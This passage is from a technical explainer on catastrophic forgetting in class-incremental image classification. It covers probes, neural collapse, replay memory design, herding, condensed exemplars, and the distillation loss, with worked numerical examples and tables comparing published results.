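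Training details affect the result too. Trivedi and Melwani also replaced the classification layer with a new one and trained it on the first ten classes, which is nearly the same as probing the last features. This gave 41.5%, five points less than the probe.

Two probes are therefore worth running. A probe on one old group alone tests whether the features still separate the classes within that group. A probe on all classes seen so far also tests whether the features separate old classes from new ones. If only the second probe does badly, the network probably never learned to distinguish old classes from new ones, because they never appeared together in training. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* treats this failure as a separate problem from forgetting. Kalb and Beyerer tested for it by freezing the feature extractor and retraining the rest of the network on all classes, and found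 that networks trained without replay couldn't distinguish trains from buses when they had learned them in different steps.

### How the size of the memory affects each kind of forgetting

Lanzillotta and colleagues used probes to study what replay protects. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet. They also tested two networks pretrained on ImageNet, one on CIFAR-100 and the other on CUB-200, which contains photographs of 200 bird species. Every test had ten steps, and they repeated the runs with three random seeds and class orders.

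The memory held a fixed percentage of each group's training data, from 0% to 100%. Every batch drew equally from each step, however few of that step's pictures were in memory. This rules out the simplest explanation for new-class bias, that the network sees too few old pictures per batch. In the class-incremental tests, the probe covered all classes, so its score is easier to compare with the network's own than in Trivedi and Melwani's example.

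A small memory prevented most deep forgetting. Shallow forgetting fell much more slowly as the memory grew, and the gap between the two closed only when the memory held nearly all the old data. Dark Experience Replay and iCaRL, which combine replay with distillation, also showed a gap. The gap was much smaller in task-incremental learning, as one would expect if competition between outputs causes a large part of it. The pretrained networks had almost no deep forgetting even with a very small memory.

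The paper gives exact figures for one variant, in which CIFAR-100 arrives in four groups of 25 classes and the features pass through an extra layer with only ten outputs. With 5% of the old data in memory, or 25 pictures per class, forgetting in percentage points was:

| Version of the problem | Shallow forgetting | Deep forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.3 | 26.2 |
| Domain-incremental | 46.4 | 35.1 |
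| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 |

The gap is clear, but 26 points of deep forgetting is a serious loss. Ten features are very few for 100 classes, which may explain some of the loss. Still, a small memory doesn't protect the features in every network.

### Neural collapse

Lanzillotta and colleagues explain the gap with neural collapse, a pattern that appears when a classifier goes on training after it already fits all its training pictures. It has three main parts:

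1. The features of all training pictures of a class shrink towards one point, the class mean.
2. The class means spread out around their common centre, at equal distances from it and with equal angles between them. Three classes end up 120 degrees apart. For K classes the cosine of the angle is −1/(K − 1).
3. The weights of each class in the classification layer line up with its class mean.

K class means arranged like this span only K − 1 directions. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so after it learns its first ten classes, its classification layer uses only nine of the 512 directions.

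When a new group arrives without replay, the network builds a new arrangement for the new classes alone. Lanzillotta and colleagues measured how much of each old class mean lay in the directions now in use. Soon after the new group arrived, this amount fell almost to zero, as low as for classes the network had never seen. Anything that still distinguishes the old classes then lies in the unused directions, where it can be detected with a probe but is inaccessible to the classification layer.

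Weight decay, a standard training method that shrinks every weight slightly at each gradient step, gradually erases the signal left in the unused directions. Once collapse is complete, the gradients no longer affect these directions, and each step multiplies the remaining signal by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, η was 0.1 and λ was 0.0001, with about 15,600 gradient steps per group. Even if collapse lasted throughout training, decay would remove only about 14% of the signal per group, or three quarters over nine groups.

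But weight decay also keeps the class means from growing longer. In the theory, longer class means scatter the old pictures more widely and make them harder to separate, so weight decay protects old information as well as destroying it. The length may matter less in practice, though. The class means grew at each step because the weights for new classes started smaller than the existing ones. When Lanzillotta and colleagues gave the new weights a matching size, the growth stopped, but forgetting and accuracy hardly changed.

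#### What the theorems assume

The theorems measure how separable two classes are by a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between their means divided by their total spread. Without replay, this ratio falls as the remaining signal decays or the class means grow. With replay, it settles at a level proportional to r² = π²/(1 − π)², where π is the share of an old class's features that behaves as if the network were still training on all its data. The result depends on several assumptions:

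- Training has reached full collapse, with zero training loss. The theory leaves out early training, which is probably when much of the forgetting begins.
- The learning rate is small enough to treat the effect of each step on the features as linear.
- Without replay, old classes behave on average like classes the network has never seen, and the pattern of their spread in the directions in use stays constant.
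- With replay, the features of an old class are a mixture of fully collapsed features and features like those of an unseen class. Batches are balanced, and all class means grow at a similar rate.
- The signal-to-noise ratio is a good stand-in for the accuracy of the best linear classifier. The link is tightest when the classes have normal distributions with equal spread.

Lanzillotta and colleagues say that any amount of replay guarantees that old classes stay separable. This guarantee depends heavily on the mixture assumption, which already places part of each old class in the collapsed arrangement. The guaranteed level can also be tiny, since r² is 1 when π is 0.5 but only 0.012 when π is 0.1. The theory doesn't give the memory size needed for a particular π, so the practical case for small memories depends on the experiments.

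#### Why the boundary stays undetermined

Suppose a network has only two features and a small memory of cat and dog pictures. It has trained on these few pictures for so long that all stored cats sit at (1, 0) and all stored dogs at (−1, 0). The rules "cat if the first feature is positive" and "cat if the first feature plus twice the second is positive" both classify every stored picture correctly.

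Cats outside the memory vary more. One might have features (0.6, −0.5). The first rule gives 0.6 and labels it a cat, but the second gives 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 and labels it a dog. Training can't correct the second rule, because the gradient on each weight is the error multiplied by the corresponding feature, and the second feature is zero in every stored picture. The full old data would include cats like this one, so a probe trained on it would find a better boundary. A network can therefore have good features and still do badly on old classes.

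Smaller memories make the problem worse, because the network squeezes a few stored pictures together more tightly than it would many. Lanzillotta and colleagues checked this on Tiny-ImageNet by building simple linear classifiers from the mean and spread of each class. Accuracy fell sharply when they left out the true spread, and fell further when they also replaced the true means with those of the stored pictures, which lay too far from the centre. A classifier that took both the mean and the spread from the memory did worse than the network itself.

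They suggest correcting these errors instead of storing more pictures, but did not build a method for this. Existing corrections for biased outputs mainly address the preference for new classes, a related but different fault.

### Lost dimensions

Zhu and Jin use "collapse" in a different sense, to mean that a network uses fewer and fewer directions as it learns. They measure this by effective rank. To compute it, they take the singular values of a matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in each direction, scale them to sum to one, and take the exponential of their entropy. Four equal values give an effective rank of 4, while proportions of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6.

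Zhu and Jin trained four types of network using plain fine-tuning, distillation, or replay of up to 2,000 stored examples. In a simple network that learned handwritten digits two at a time, plain fine-tuning reduced the effective rank of the features from about 45 after the second pair to about 12 after the fourth, while forgetting rose. With replay, the rank kept growing and the network forgot almost nothing. They conclude that rank collapse drives forgetting, because a network that can't form new feature directions has lost plasticity and has to overwrite old ones.

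Zhu and Jin's own results leave room for doubt. A recurrent network had a low feature rank under all three methods but forgot almost nothing when trained with replay. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, distillation led to the worst collapse of the early layers' weights, yet accuracy late in training was nearly 60%, against about 20% for plain fine-tuning. Those scores are puzzling because Zhu and Jin describe the test as class-incremental with five classes per step, and a network that knew only the newest five classes could score at most 5% after the twentieth step. The test may have been easier than that description suggests.

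Neural collapse could also explain the falling rank. A network that trains on five classes at a time needs only four directions to separate them, so its rank should drop whether or not it could still learn new classes. To show that lost rank causes forgetting, an experiment would have to change the rank while keeping the training data the same.

### Features that move without forgetting

A change in a network's features doesn't prove that it has forgotten a task. In *Learning continually with representational drift*, van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025) use "representational drift" for a lasting, cumulative change in how a network represents a task while its performance on that task stays the same. If performance also falls, they call it forgetting. The term "representational drift" comes from neuroscience, where researchers have seen the responses of individual neurons change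 over weeks while an animal's behaviour stayed stable.

Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, looked for drift in a ResNet-18 that learned 100 ImageNet classes in 20 steps. After every step, they ran the same held-out pictures from the first group of classes through the network and compared their features. With replay, the network kept its accuracy on old groups while the features moved further from their original values at each step. Late layers moved faster than early ones. The classes remained recognisable because pictures of the same class stayed close together as their features moved.

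The researchers then added a penalty for moving the features of the first group. Strengthening the penalty reduced this movement but left accuracy on the first group unchanged, and the network learned new groups less well. With elastic weight consolidation, at the high strength they used, the features barely moved and the network also learned later groups poorly. Holding features still can therefore make new groups harder to learn, although the penalty may have hindered learning in other ways too.

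These tests were task-incremental, and the memory held 300 pictures per class, nearly a quarter of the original data. With a small memory and one shared softmax, the classification layer might not adapt well enough as the features change. Rebuffi and colleagues warn that whenever the feature extractor changes, the weights of every class must change too, or the outputs become unreliable.

### Where the accounts agree and conflict

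The studies that compare layers all find that late layers change more than early ones. Si and Qin found that late layers also change most in networks that forget very little, so although a similarity score between old and new features can show where a network changed, only an accuracy test can show whether the change did harm.

The main disagreement is over how much old information survives without replay. Trivedi and Melwani think most of it does. Lanzillotta and colleagues also find that some survives, but their measurements put forgotten classes in the same position as classes the network never learned. Both could be right about the probe scores, since general-purpose features can separate many classes they were not trained on. The distinction matters little to someone who has kept the old data, because retraining the classification layer will recover whatever the features can support,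 but someone who has deleted the data can't count on that recovery.

The table lists common symptoms with a test for each. More than one cause may be at work in the same network.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The network labels most old pictures as new classes | New pictures push the old logits down and too little pushes them back | Add up the columns of the confusion matrix by group |
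| Old classes score badly, but a probe on all classes does well | Shallow forgetting: the classification layer no longer fits the features | Retrain only the classification layer on data from all classes |
| A probe on one old group does worse than it used to | Deep forgetting: the features have lost information | Run the probe on a saved copy and on a network that never saw the group |
| Probes on single groups do well, but a probe on all classes does badly | The network never saw the classes together | Look for confusion between similar classes from different groups |
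| New classes score badly and the network favours early ones | The network has become too rigid | Measure new-class accuracy, then repeat the step with weaker protection |
| Features change, but old accuracy holds | Representational drift | Track accuracy and feature similarity together after each step |

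## Choosing which old examples to keep and how to replay them

Most replay methods give every old class an equal share of the memory. They differ in whether the total memory stays fixed or grows as new classes arrive.

### Two ways to divide the memory

In iCaRL, Rebuffi and colleagues fix the total number of exemplars at K, so after t classes each class keeps m = K/t of them, rounded down. With the usual total of 2,000 for CIFAR-100, each class has 200 exemplars after the first ten classes and 20 after all 100.

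iCaRL trains on the memory left from the previous step and cuts the old classes back afterwards. With ten classes per step, the tenth step therefore starts with 22 pictures for each of the 90 old classes. The network never trains on the final set of 20 per class, but iCaRL does classify with it, because it assigns each test picture to the class whose exemplars have the nearest average features.

The other rule stores a fixed number of examples per class. Each class then keeps all its stored examples as new classes are added, but the memory grows without limit. Enlarging a fixed-size memory later helps less than one might hope, because the method can't recover pictures it has already discarded.

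Castro and colleagues tried both rules on CIFAR-100. The table gives average incremental accuracy, leaving out the first step:

| Classes per step | 2,000 in total | 50 per class | 75 per class | 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.4 | 62.4 | 66.9 | 68.6 |
| 10 | 63.6 | 62.7 | 65.7 | 68.5 |
| 20 | 63.7 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 67.3 |

Going from 50 to 100 exemplars per class adds four to six points, but the benefit depends on the method. With ten classes per step, a version of iCaRL that classifies with its trained classification layer gained only 2.1 points from the same change.

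The second column is surprising because keeping 50 pictures per class does slightly worse than keeping a fixed total of 2,000, even though it comes to 5,000 pictures by the end. Castro and colleagues think that with 50 per class, the early networks had too few exemplars and that this also weakened the later ones. With ten classes per step, the fixed total provides 200 pictures per old class in the second step, 100 in the third and 66 in the fourth, and drops below 50 only in the sixth. Their explanation is plausible, but the differences are a point or less, and the results with the fixed total varied by 1.1 to 1.6 points (one standard deviation) between class orders.

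Extra memory also brings diminishing returns. In Subedi's experiments, final accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 34.0% with 500 replayed exemplars in total, 44.0% with 2,000 and 47.3% with 4,000.

### Herding, step by step

Herding selects exemplars whose average features stay close to the average of the whole class. iCaRL runs it once per class, at the end of the step that introduced the class, while all the training pictures are still there:

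1. Run every training picture of the class through the feature extractor and compute the mean of the features, μ.
2. Choose the picture whose features are closest to μ.
3. For each remaining picture, calculate what the average of the exemplars would become if it joined them. Choose the picture that brings this average closest to μ.
4. Repeat the third step until there are m exemplars, and keep them in the order of selection.

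In symbols, the k-th exemplar p_k is the picture x that minimises

‖ μ − [φ(x) + φ(p_1) + … + φ(p_(k−1))] / k ‖

Suppose a class has four pictures and the network has a single feature, with values 0, 1, 2 and 9. The mean is 3.

| Pick | Average if each candidate joins | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 gives 0; 1 gives 1; 2 gives 2; 9 gives 9 | 2 |
| Second | 0 gives 1; 1 gives 1.5; 9 gives 5.5 | 1 |
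| Third | 0 gives 1; 9 gives 4 | 9 |

Herding picks 2, 1 and 9, which average 4. Choosing the three pictures closest to the mean would give 2, 1 and 0, which average 1. Herding ends up closer to the mean of 3 because it includes the outlier, 9, to balance the two low values.

Anyone who implements this should exclude pictures already in the list. The algorithm printed in the iCaRL paper doesn't, and on these four values it would pick 2 three times in a row and then 9. Subedi's version of the formula includes the exclusion. iCaRL also scales every feature vector to length 1, which the example leaves out.

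The name "herding" doesn't always refer to the same procedure. Castro and colleagues describe theirs as a list sorted by distance to the mean. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar, 2026) also describes herding as taking the samples closest to the mean. These may just be loose summaries, but anyone who follows them literally will store 0 where iCaRL stores 9.

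The order of the list matters when new classes arrive and the method has to drop some exemplars from each old class. The full data are gone by then, so it can't recompute μ and choose again. But it can keep the first m entries, which are exactly what herding would have selected if the quota had been m from the start. Cutting 2, 1, 9 to its first two entries leaves an average of 1.5, while dropping the 2 would leave an average of 5. Random selection is just as convenient, since any part of a random sample is itself a random sample.

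### Whether the choice matters

Castro and colleagues compared three ways of choosing exemplars on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 exemplars and ten classes per step. Herding averaged 63.6% accuracy and random choice 63.1%, a difference well within the variation between class orders. A third method sorted the pictures into ten bins by distance to the class mean and drew from each bin in proportion to its size. It scored only 59.1%, which is hard to explain because such a sample should look much like a random one. The list may have stayed in bin order, so that cutting it from the end removed whole bins, but the paper doesn't discuss this.

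In *Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning*, Javed and Shafait (2018) reimplemented iCaRL and compared herding with random selection, keeping everything else the same. They found no significant difference between the two over several class orders on CIFAR-100. They attribute this to the feature extractor changing at every step, so images that matched the class mean when herding chose them may no longer match it one step later.

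Another reason to expect little difference is that the average of 20 random pictures is already fairly close to the class mean, with an error of roughly 1/√20, or 22%, of the spread of the class. With five pictures the error is 45%, so careful selection should help more when the memory is very small. Even a perfect match to the mean does not ensure that the chosen pictures reflect the spread of the class, which a classifier also needs to place its boundaries well.

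If herding becomes less effective because the features change, choosing exemplars again after every step should help. Subedi's Uniform Herding keeps a pool of up to three candidates for every exemplar it replays, and after each step it runs herding again for every class, using the current features. When Subedi replaced herding with random choice in this method, final accuracy fell from 44.0% to 41.6% and forgetting rose by 1.2 points. This is the best evidence here that selection matters, but it comes from three runs with one class order, and Subedi warns that three runs are too few to measure such a small difference reliably.

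The small advantage over iCaRL is harder to interpret, because the two methods also differ in their loss functions and in how many pictures they store. Someone with room for Uniform Herding's 6,000 pictures could replay all of them, but Subedi didn't test that. Subedi proposes a follow-up that varies only whether the method refreshes its choice.

More elaborate methods treat the choice of exemplars as an optimisation problem. *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* compares several such methods on CIFAR-100 in ten steps, with each method keeping 20 real images per class. Their final accuracy ranges from 22.7% to 36.0%, against 25.9% for iCaRL. The best, PBCS, took 9.8 hours to run, while iCaRL took 0.9. The methods differ in more than their selection rule, and other papers report well over 40% for iCaRL with as many exemplars, so the comparison is weak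 evidence that selection caused the gains. Tamajo and colleagues conclude from the literature that such methods add complexity and computation for modest improvements, and that random choice with equal numbers per class does about as well as herding.

Random choice with equal class quotas is a sensible default for most systems. Herding needs only one pass through the new data, so it's still worth trying if the system classifies by class means, as iCaRL and Uniform Herding do, because the exemplars then define the classifier directly.

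### Mixing old pictures into the batches

The simplest way to replay is to merge the exemplars with the new data and shuffle, as iCaRL does. New pictures then dominate, because there are so many more of them. Another common way is to fill half of each batch from the memory. In Tamajo and colleagues' notation the loss is

α · (mean loss on the memory) + (1 − α) · (mean loss on the new data)

with α usually set to 1/2. A third way is to give every class the same number of places in the batch, whether old or new.

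The table works these out for the tenth step on CIFAR-100, with batches of 128 pictures, 5,000 new pictures from ten classes and 1,980 stored ones from 90 classes:

| Mixing rule | Old pictures per batch | Per old class | Per new class | Uses of each stored picture per pass through the new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge and shuffle | 36 | 0.4 | 9.2 | 1 |
| Half and half | 64 | 0.7 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
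| Equal classes | 115 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 23 |

In half-and-half batches, each new class still appears nine times as often as each old one. Giving every class an equal share removes that difference, but each stored picture then appears 23 times as often as each new one, so the network can easily memorise the exemplars. A pass through the new data also takes about seven times as many batches as with merging. Balanced batches alone don't prevent shallow forgetting, which Lanzillotta and colleagues found even when batches drew equally from every step.

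Random crops and mirror images reduce the repetition somewhat. Subedi applies them afresh each time a stored picture enters a batch. Each batch has 128 new pictures and 64 old ones, but changing the number of old ones had little effect on final accuracy, which was 42.5% with 32, 44.0% with 64 and 44.2% with 128. Over the ranges Subedi tried, the number of different pictures in the memory mattered far more than how many of them went into each batch.

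Stored pictures can also protect old classes without serving as training examples. A method called A-GEM, a cheaper version of gradient episodic memory, computes the gradient g_old on a batch of stored pictures and compares it with the gradient g_new on the new batch. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, the method removes the conflicting part:

g = g_new − [(g_new · g_old) / (g_old · g_old)] · g_old

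With g_old = (1, 0) and g_new = (−1, 2), the result is (0, 2), which leaves the old loss unchanged to a first approximation. The constraint prevents further damage on the stored pictures, but unlike replay, it doesn't train the network to improve on them.

### Reservoir sampling for streams

Herding and equal quotas assume that data arrive in clear steps, with all the pictures of a class available at once. In a continuous stream, the system sees each picture once and may not know when a new class will start. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Drift and Dependence*, name reservoir sampling as a typical choice for managing a replay memory. It needs only a counter:

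1. Store the first K pictures.
2. When the n-th picture arrives, draw a random whole number from 1 to n.
3. If the number is K or less, put the new picture in that slot and discard the one that was there. Otherwise discard the new picture.

After n pictures, each one has the same chance, K/n, of being in the memory. The newest picture enters with this probability. Each earlier picture had a K/(n − 1) chance of being in the memory before the draw and, if it was there, stays with probability (n − 1)/n. Multiplying the two gives K/n.

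The memory therefore holds about the same mix of examples as the stream, including its imbalances. If one picture in a thousand shows a rare class, a memory of 2,000 will hold about two of them. Keeping a separate reservoir for each class avoids this if the pictures have labels. Subedi uses such reservoirs to maintain the candidate pools.

### Equal memory, unequal forgetting

Giving each class the same number of exemplars does not protect all classes equally. Tamajo and colleagues measured the differences in 1,200 training steps, sampled from many class orders on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The memory held a random 8%, 20% or 40% of each old class, and half of every batch came from it. They looked at the second and third steps of each sequence and expressed a class's forgetting as the share of its original accuracy it lost, so a class that fell from 80% to 60% has a forgetting of 0.25.

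On CIFAR-100, the most and least forgotten classes differed in forgetting by an average of 0.59 after the second step and 0.62 after the third. On Tiny-ImageNet, the differences were 0.70 and 0.71. In 12% of the steps, the least forgotten class improved slightly. Comparing only the two extreme classes exaggerates the problem, and the difference between extremes tends to grow with the number of classes. But the more forgotten half of the classes also lost 0.25 to 0.28 more than the other half, and this gap stayed nearly constant from the second step to the third. Some of this gap must be due to chance, especially on Tiny-ImageNet, which has only 50 test pictures per class.

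To find out why, Tamajo and colleagues followed the gradients in the classification layer. For each old class they took the gradient g that its complete original data would have given, and measured how strongly three other influences pushed against it during the step. Each was then compared with the eventual ranking of the classes by forgetting:

| Influence on an old class | Rank correlation, CIFAR-100 | Rank correlation, Tiny-ImageNet |
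|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between its exemplars and its full data | 0.86 to 0.88 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Gradients from the new classes | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.46 to 0.53 |
| The same mismatch in the other old classes | 0.19 to 0.20 | 0.36 to 0.40 |

Part of the correlation in the first row is probably built into the measure, so the row explains less than it appears to. The measure is −(b · g)/‖g‖, where b is the gradient from the exemplars minus g. Once the network fits the exemplars of a class almost perfectly, their gradient is close to zero, so b is close to −g and the measure is close to ‖g‖. ‖g‖ is large when the network does badly on the original data, which is nearly the same as having forgotten the class. Tamajo and colleagues acknowledge that prediction doesn't establish a cause. They also report controlled experiments in which pressure from the new classes seemed to increase the mismatch,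 which would fit the earlier account of new pictures pushing old logits down.

The measure requires all the old data, so a deployed system can't use it as a warning signal. A predictor that is much easier to compute is the average logit the model gives an old class on new pictures before training on them. It worked moderately well in second steps, but its correlation with forgetting was only 0.25 in the third steps on Tiny-ImageNet. For now, the practical response is to report the accuracy of the worst classes along with the average, particularly where forgetting a single class would do harm.

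### A theory of what a small memory costs

Gong and colleagues study how far the loss on the replayed and new pictures can differ from the true loss on all the data those pictures represent. They consider T steps with n training examples each, and a memory that holds m random examples from every earlier step. One of the two terms in their upper bound depends on an effective sample size

N = 1 / [(T − 1)/m + 1/n]

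and shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, if the other quantities in the term stay the same. For CIFAR-100 in ten steps, n is 5,000, and 20 exemplars per class make m = 200, so N is 22.1. With unlimited new data it would rise only to m/(T − 1), or 22.2. Doubling the memory raises it to 44.1 and cuts the term by 29%. (Only the ratios between these numbers mean anything, because the formula adds up the losses of the steps instead of averaging them.) More pictures of the new classes therefore can't make up for having few of the old.

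Gong and colleagues tested this with a linear model and eight steps, on artificial data whose true loss they could calculate exactly. As n grew, the measured gap levelled off, as the formula predicts. When they increased the memory size m, the gap shrank in proportion to m^−0.44, close to the predicted m^−0.5. The formula was less accurate for the number of steps, N. Going from two steps to 16 more than tripled the gap per step, while N alone predicts a decrease. They attribute the growth to the other quantities in the bound, which measure how the features and the weights come to depend on the particular pictures in the memory.

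According to the paper, the effective-sample term does not measure forgetting. A network can have a small gap and still do badly on old classes if it does equally badly on the exemplars. The bound is also loose in absolute terms, so it can't be used to calculate how many images to store for a target accuracy. It assumes random exemplars, so it doesn't apply to herding.

In a second part of the study, Gong and colleagues measured how well the gradients of old and new classes agreed on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, giving less weight to directions in which the gradients were unstable. With plain replay, better agreement went with less forgetting. The correlation was −0.95 on CIFAR-100 and −0.80 on Tiny-ImageNet, after controlling for the number of steps and the age of the old classes. It was somewhat weaker for a version of Dark Experience Replay, which also stores old logits, and close to zero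 for iCaRL (0.08 and 0.13). Gradient agreement may therefore be useful to monitor in plain replay, but not in every replay method.

### When the original pictures can't stay

Old images may take up too much space, or a rule may forbid keeping them. These problems need different solutions, since storing a compact copy of a patient's scan solves only the space problem.

#### Generated pictures

Generative replay, a modern successor to Robins's pseudopatterns, trains a second network to produce pictures of the old classes. Its main weakness is that this network has to learn new classes too, and can forget the old ones in the process. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Memory Replay*, add that the generated pictures don't always match their labels. Iscen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Memory-Efficient Incremental Learning Through Feature Adaptation*, noted that generative replay had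 worked only on simple, low-resolution pictures or in combination with real ones. Image generators have improved greatly since then, so that objection has weakened more than the one about forgetting.

#### Stored features

Iscen and colleagues store the features of old pictures instead of the pictures themselves. A ResNet-18 produces 512 features per picture, which take 2,048 bytes at four bytes each. An uncompressed colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels takes 196,608 bytes, about a hundred times as much, though JPEG compression would make the gap much smaller. For CIFAR-100, storing features saves only a third of the space, because a whole picture takes just 3,072 bytes.

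Features go out of date when the feature extractor changes, which is why Rebuffi and colleagues insist on storing images. Iscen and colleagues update them at the end of each step:

1. Run the new pictures through both the old and the new feature extractor, which gives two feature vectors per picture.
2. Train a small network to turn the old vector into the new one.
3. Apply this network to all the stored features.
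4. Train a classifier on the updated old features together with the features of the new pictures.

This works only if the features of old classes move in roughly the same way as those of new classes. Errors can also build up, since the features of the first classes are converted again at every step. Replaying features trains only the classifier, because the stored vectors are the feature extractor's output, so Iscen and colleagues use distillation to protect the feature extractor. They report the highest accuracy on ImageNet among the methods they compared, with at most a tenth of the memory used by methods that store images.

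#### One average per class

Exemplar-free methods store only statistics, often just the mean feature vector of each class, called a prototype. Adding random noise to a prototype gives artificial features for training the classifier. If the network trains from scratch, its features change a lot from step to step, so most of the effort goes into keeping the prototypes up to date.

LDC (learnable drift compensation) learns a conversion from old to new features, much as Iscen and colleagues do. ADC (adversarial drift compensation) slightly alters new pictures until the old network places them near an old prototype, then measures how far their features move in the new network. FeCAM avoids this drift by freezing the feature extractor after the first step, and stores the spread of each class along with its mean.

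#### Condensed pictures

Condensation produces a few artificial pictures that carry more information than the same number of real ones. Kong and colleagues start from random real pictures and use gradient descent to change the pixels so that the pictures' features match those of the full class as closely as possible. They repeat this with recent versions of the network as it trains. In tests with iCaRL, condensed pictures worked better than real ones when the memory was small but worse as it grew, because condensation always loses some information.

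They then combined ten condensed pictures per class with ten real ones, chosen to complement them. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-100 in ten steps, always with 20 pictures per class. BEEF, like FOSTER, adds parts to the network:

| Method | 20 real | 20 condensed | 10 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 44.4 | 43.7 | 45.2 |
| BEEF | 53.5 | 57.3 | 59.6 |
| FOSTER | 65.1 | 64.1 | 66.6 |

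The mixture is best each time, but it gains only 0.8 points over real pictures for iCaRL and 1.5 for FOSTER. With five steps of 20 classes, the gain for iCaRL is larger, from 48.7% to 56.2%.

*Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* reduces the memory to between one and five condensed pictures per class. Its method, ProtoCore, uses a pretrained image decoder, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture, and adjusts those numbers until the picture's features match the class prototype. During later steps, it adds random noise to those features to make up for the lack of variety. The noise spreads equally in all directions, unlike the features of real classes, and the paper lists this as a limitation.

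The following figures for final accuracy all come from that study:

| Method | Stored pictures per class | CIFAR-100, 10 steps | CIFAR-100, 50 steps | ImageNet-1000, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBCS | 20 real | 36.0 | 14.6 | 6.0 |
| iCaRL | 20 real | 25.9 | 11.3 | 5.1 |
| ProtoCore | 20 real and 1 condensed | 37.5 | 24.1 | 14.2 |
| ProtoCore | 5 condensed | 31.2 | 15.3 | 9.0 |
| ProtoCore | 1 condensed | 18.3 | 12.3 | 6.6 |
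| ADC | none | 18.7 | 11.3 | 6.0 |
| LDC | none | 17.5 | 9.1 | 4.8 |

When CIFAR-100 is learned in ten steps, storing five condensed pictures per class gives a score about five points lower than that of the best method that stores 20 real ones. With no stored pictures, the score is 17 points lower than that method's and seven lower than iCaRL's. Storing a single condensed picture is no better than storing none. In the two longer tests, ADC catches up with iCaRL, but both score very low, and LDC stays behind. iCaRL scores much lower here than elsewhere, so these differences may not carry over to other test settings.

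#### What these methods store instead

"Exemplar-free" methods can still store data, sometimes more than methods that keep old examples. According to *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation*, LDC and ADC keep a full copy of an earlier network, which takes 46 and 44 MB respectively on CIFAR-100, while methods that keep 20 real pictures per class need 6.2 MB. The paper lists 0 MB for FeCAM, but that figure can't include FeCAM's record of how each class's features spread. For 512 features, one full covariance matrix, the usual way to describe this spread, takes about 1 MB.

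The 0.26 MB listed for ProtoCore is too little to include the pretrained decoder, which the system needs whenever it condenses a new class. The decoder also gives ProtoCore knowledge from outside images that the other methods don't have. ProtoCore took 6.6 hours to run, about seven times as long as iCaRL.

The ProtoCore paper argues that condensed pictures protect privacy because they aren't identical to real ones, but a picture can differ from the original and still reveal who is in it. Kong and colleagues' condensed pictures even start out as real ones. A team that must delete personal data would have to test separately whether anyone can recognise or reconstruct the originals from what it keeps, including stored features and old networks.

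If space is the only concern, the choice between storing a copy of the network and storing old pictures depends on the size of the pictures. A copy of a ResNet-18 takes up 45 MB. That is enough space for about 14,600 CIFAR-100 pictures, or 29% of the training set, but only about 230 uncompressed ImageNet pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, fewer than one for every four classes.

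## Using the old network as a teacher: distillation losses

In distillation, the saved copy of the old network is called the teacher and the new network the student. Both start the step with the same weights, and an extra term in the student's loss grows the more its outputs differ from the teacher's on the same picture. The system needs the teacher only during training and can delete it afterward.

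Distillation began as a way to compress models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained small networks to imitate large ones or groups of them. Researchers soon began using an earlier version of the same network as the teacher.

### Soft targets and temperature

A trained network's output gives a probability for every class, whereas an ordinary label gives only the correct class. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking the BMW for a carrot. Targets that include these probabilities are called soft targets, and they show which classes resemble each other and which pictures are borderline.

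Often these probabilities are too small to affect the loss. One handwritten 2 might have a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 it is the other way round. The difference is informative, but cross-entropy barely registers it. The remedy is to divide every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

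The table shows the effect on the logits used earlier and on those of a more confident network:

| Logits | Probabilities at T = 1 | Probabilities at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 |
| 10, 3, 0 | 0.9990, 0.0009, 0.00005 | 0.964, 0.029, 0.0065 |

The order of the classes stays the same, but the wrong classes now get a larger share of the probability. In the second row, the runner-up's probability is 32 times higher. Teacher and student use the same temperature during training, and the student returns to T = 1 afterwards.

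If the teacher's softened probability for class k is p_k and the student's is q_k, the gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's logit for that class is (q_k − p_k)/T. The two networks are identical when training on the new classes begins, so this gradient is zero until training changes the old outputs. Suppose the teacher's logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the student's have become 1, 1 and 0. At T = 2 the gradients are −0.061, +0.038 and +0.023, so the next update raises the first logit and lowers the other two.

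Raising the temperature also weakens the gradient, roughly in proportion to 1/T². Hinton and colleagues therefore multiply the distillation loss by T² when they combine it with a loss on ordinary labels. Not every later paper includes this factor, which at T = 2 makes the distillation loss four times as strong for the same nominal weight. At very high temperatures, distillation becomes equivalent to minimising the squared difference between the two sets of logits, after shifting each set to have a mean of zero.

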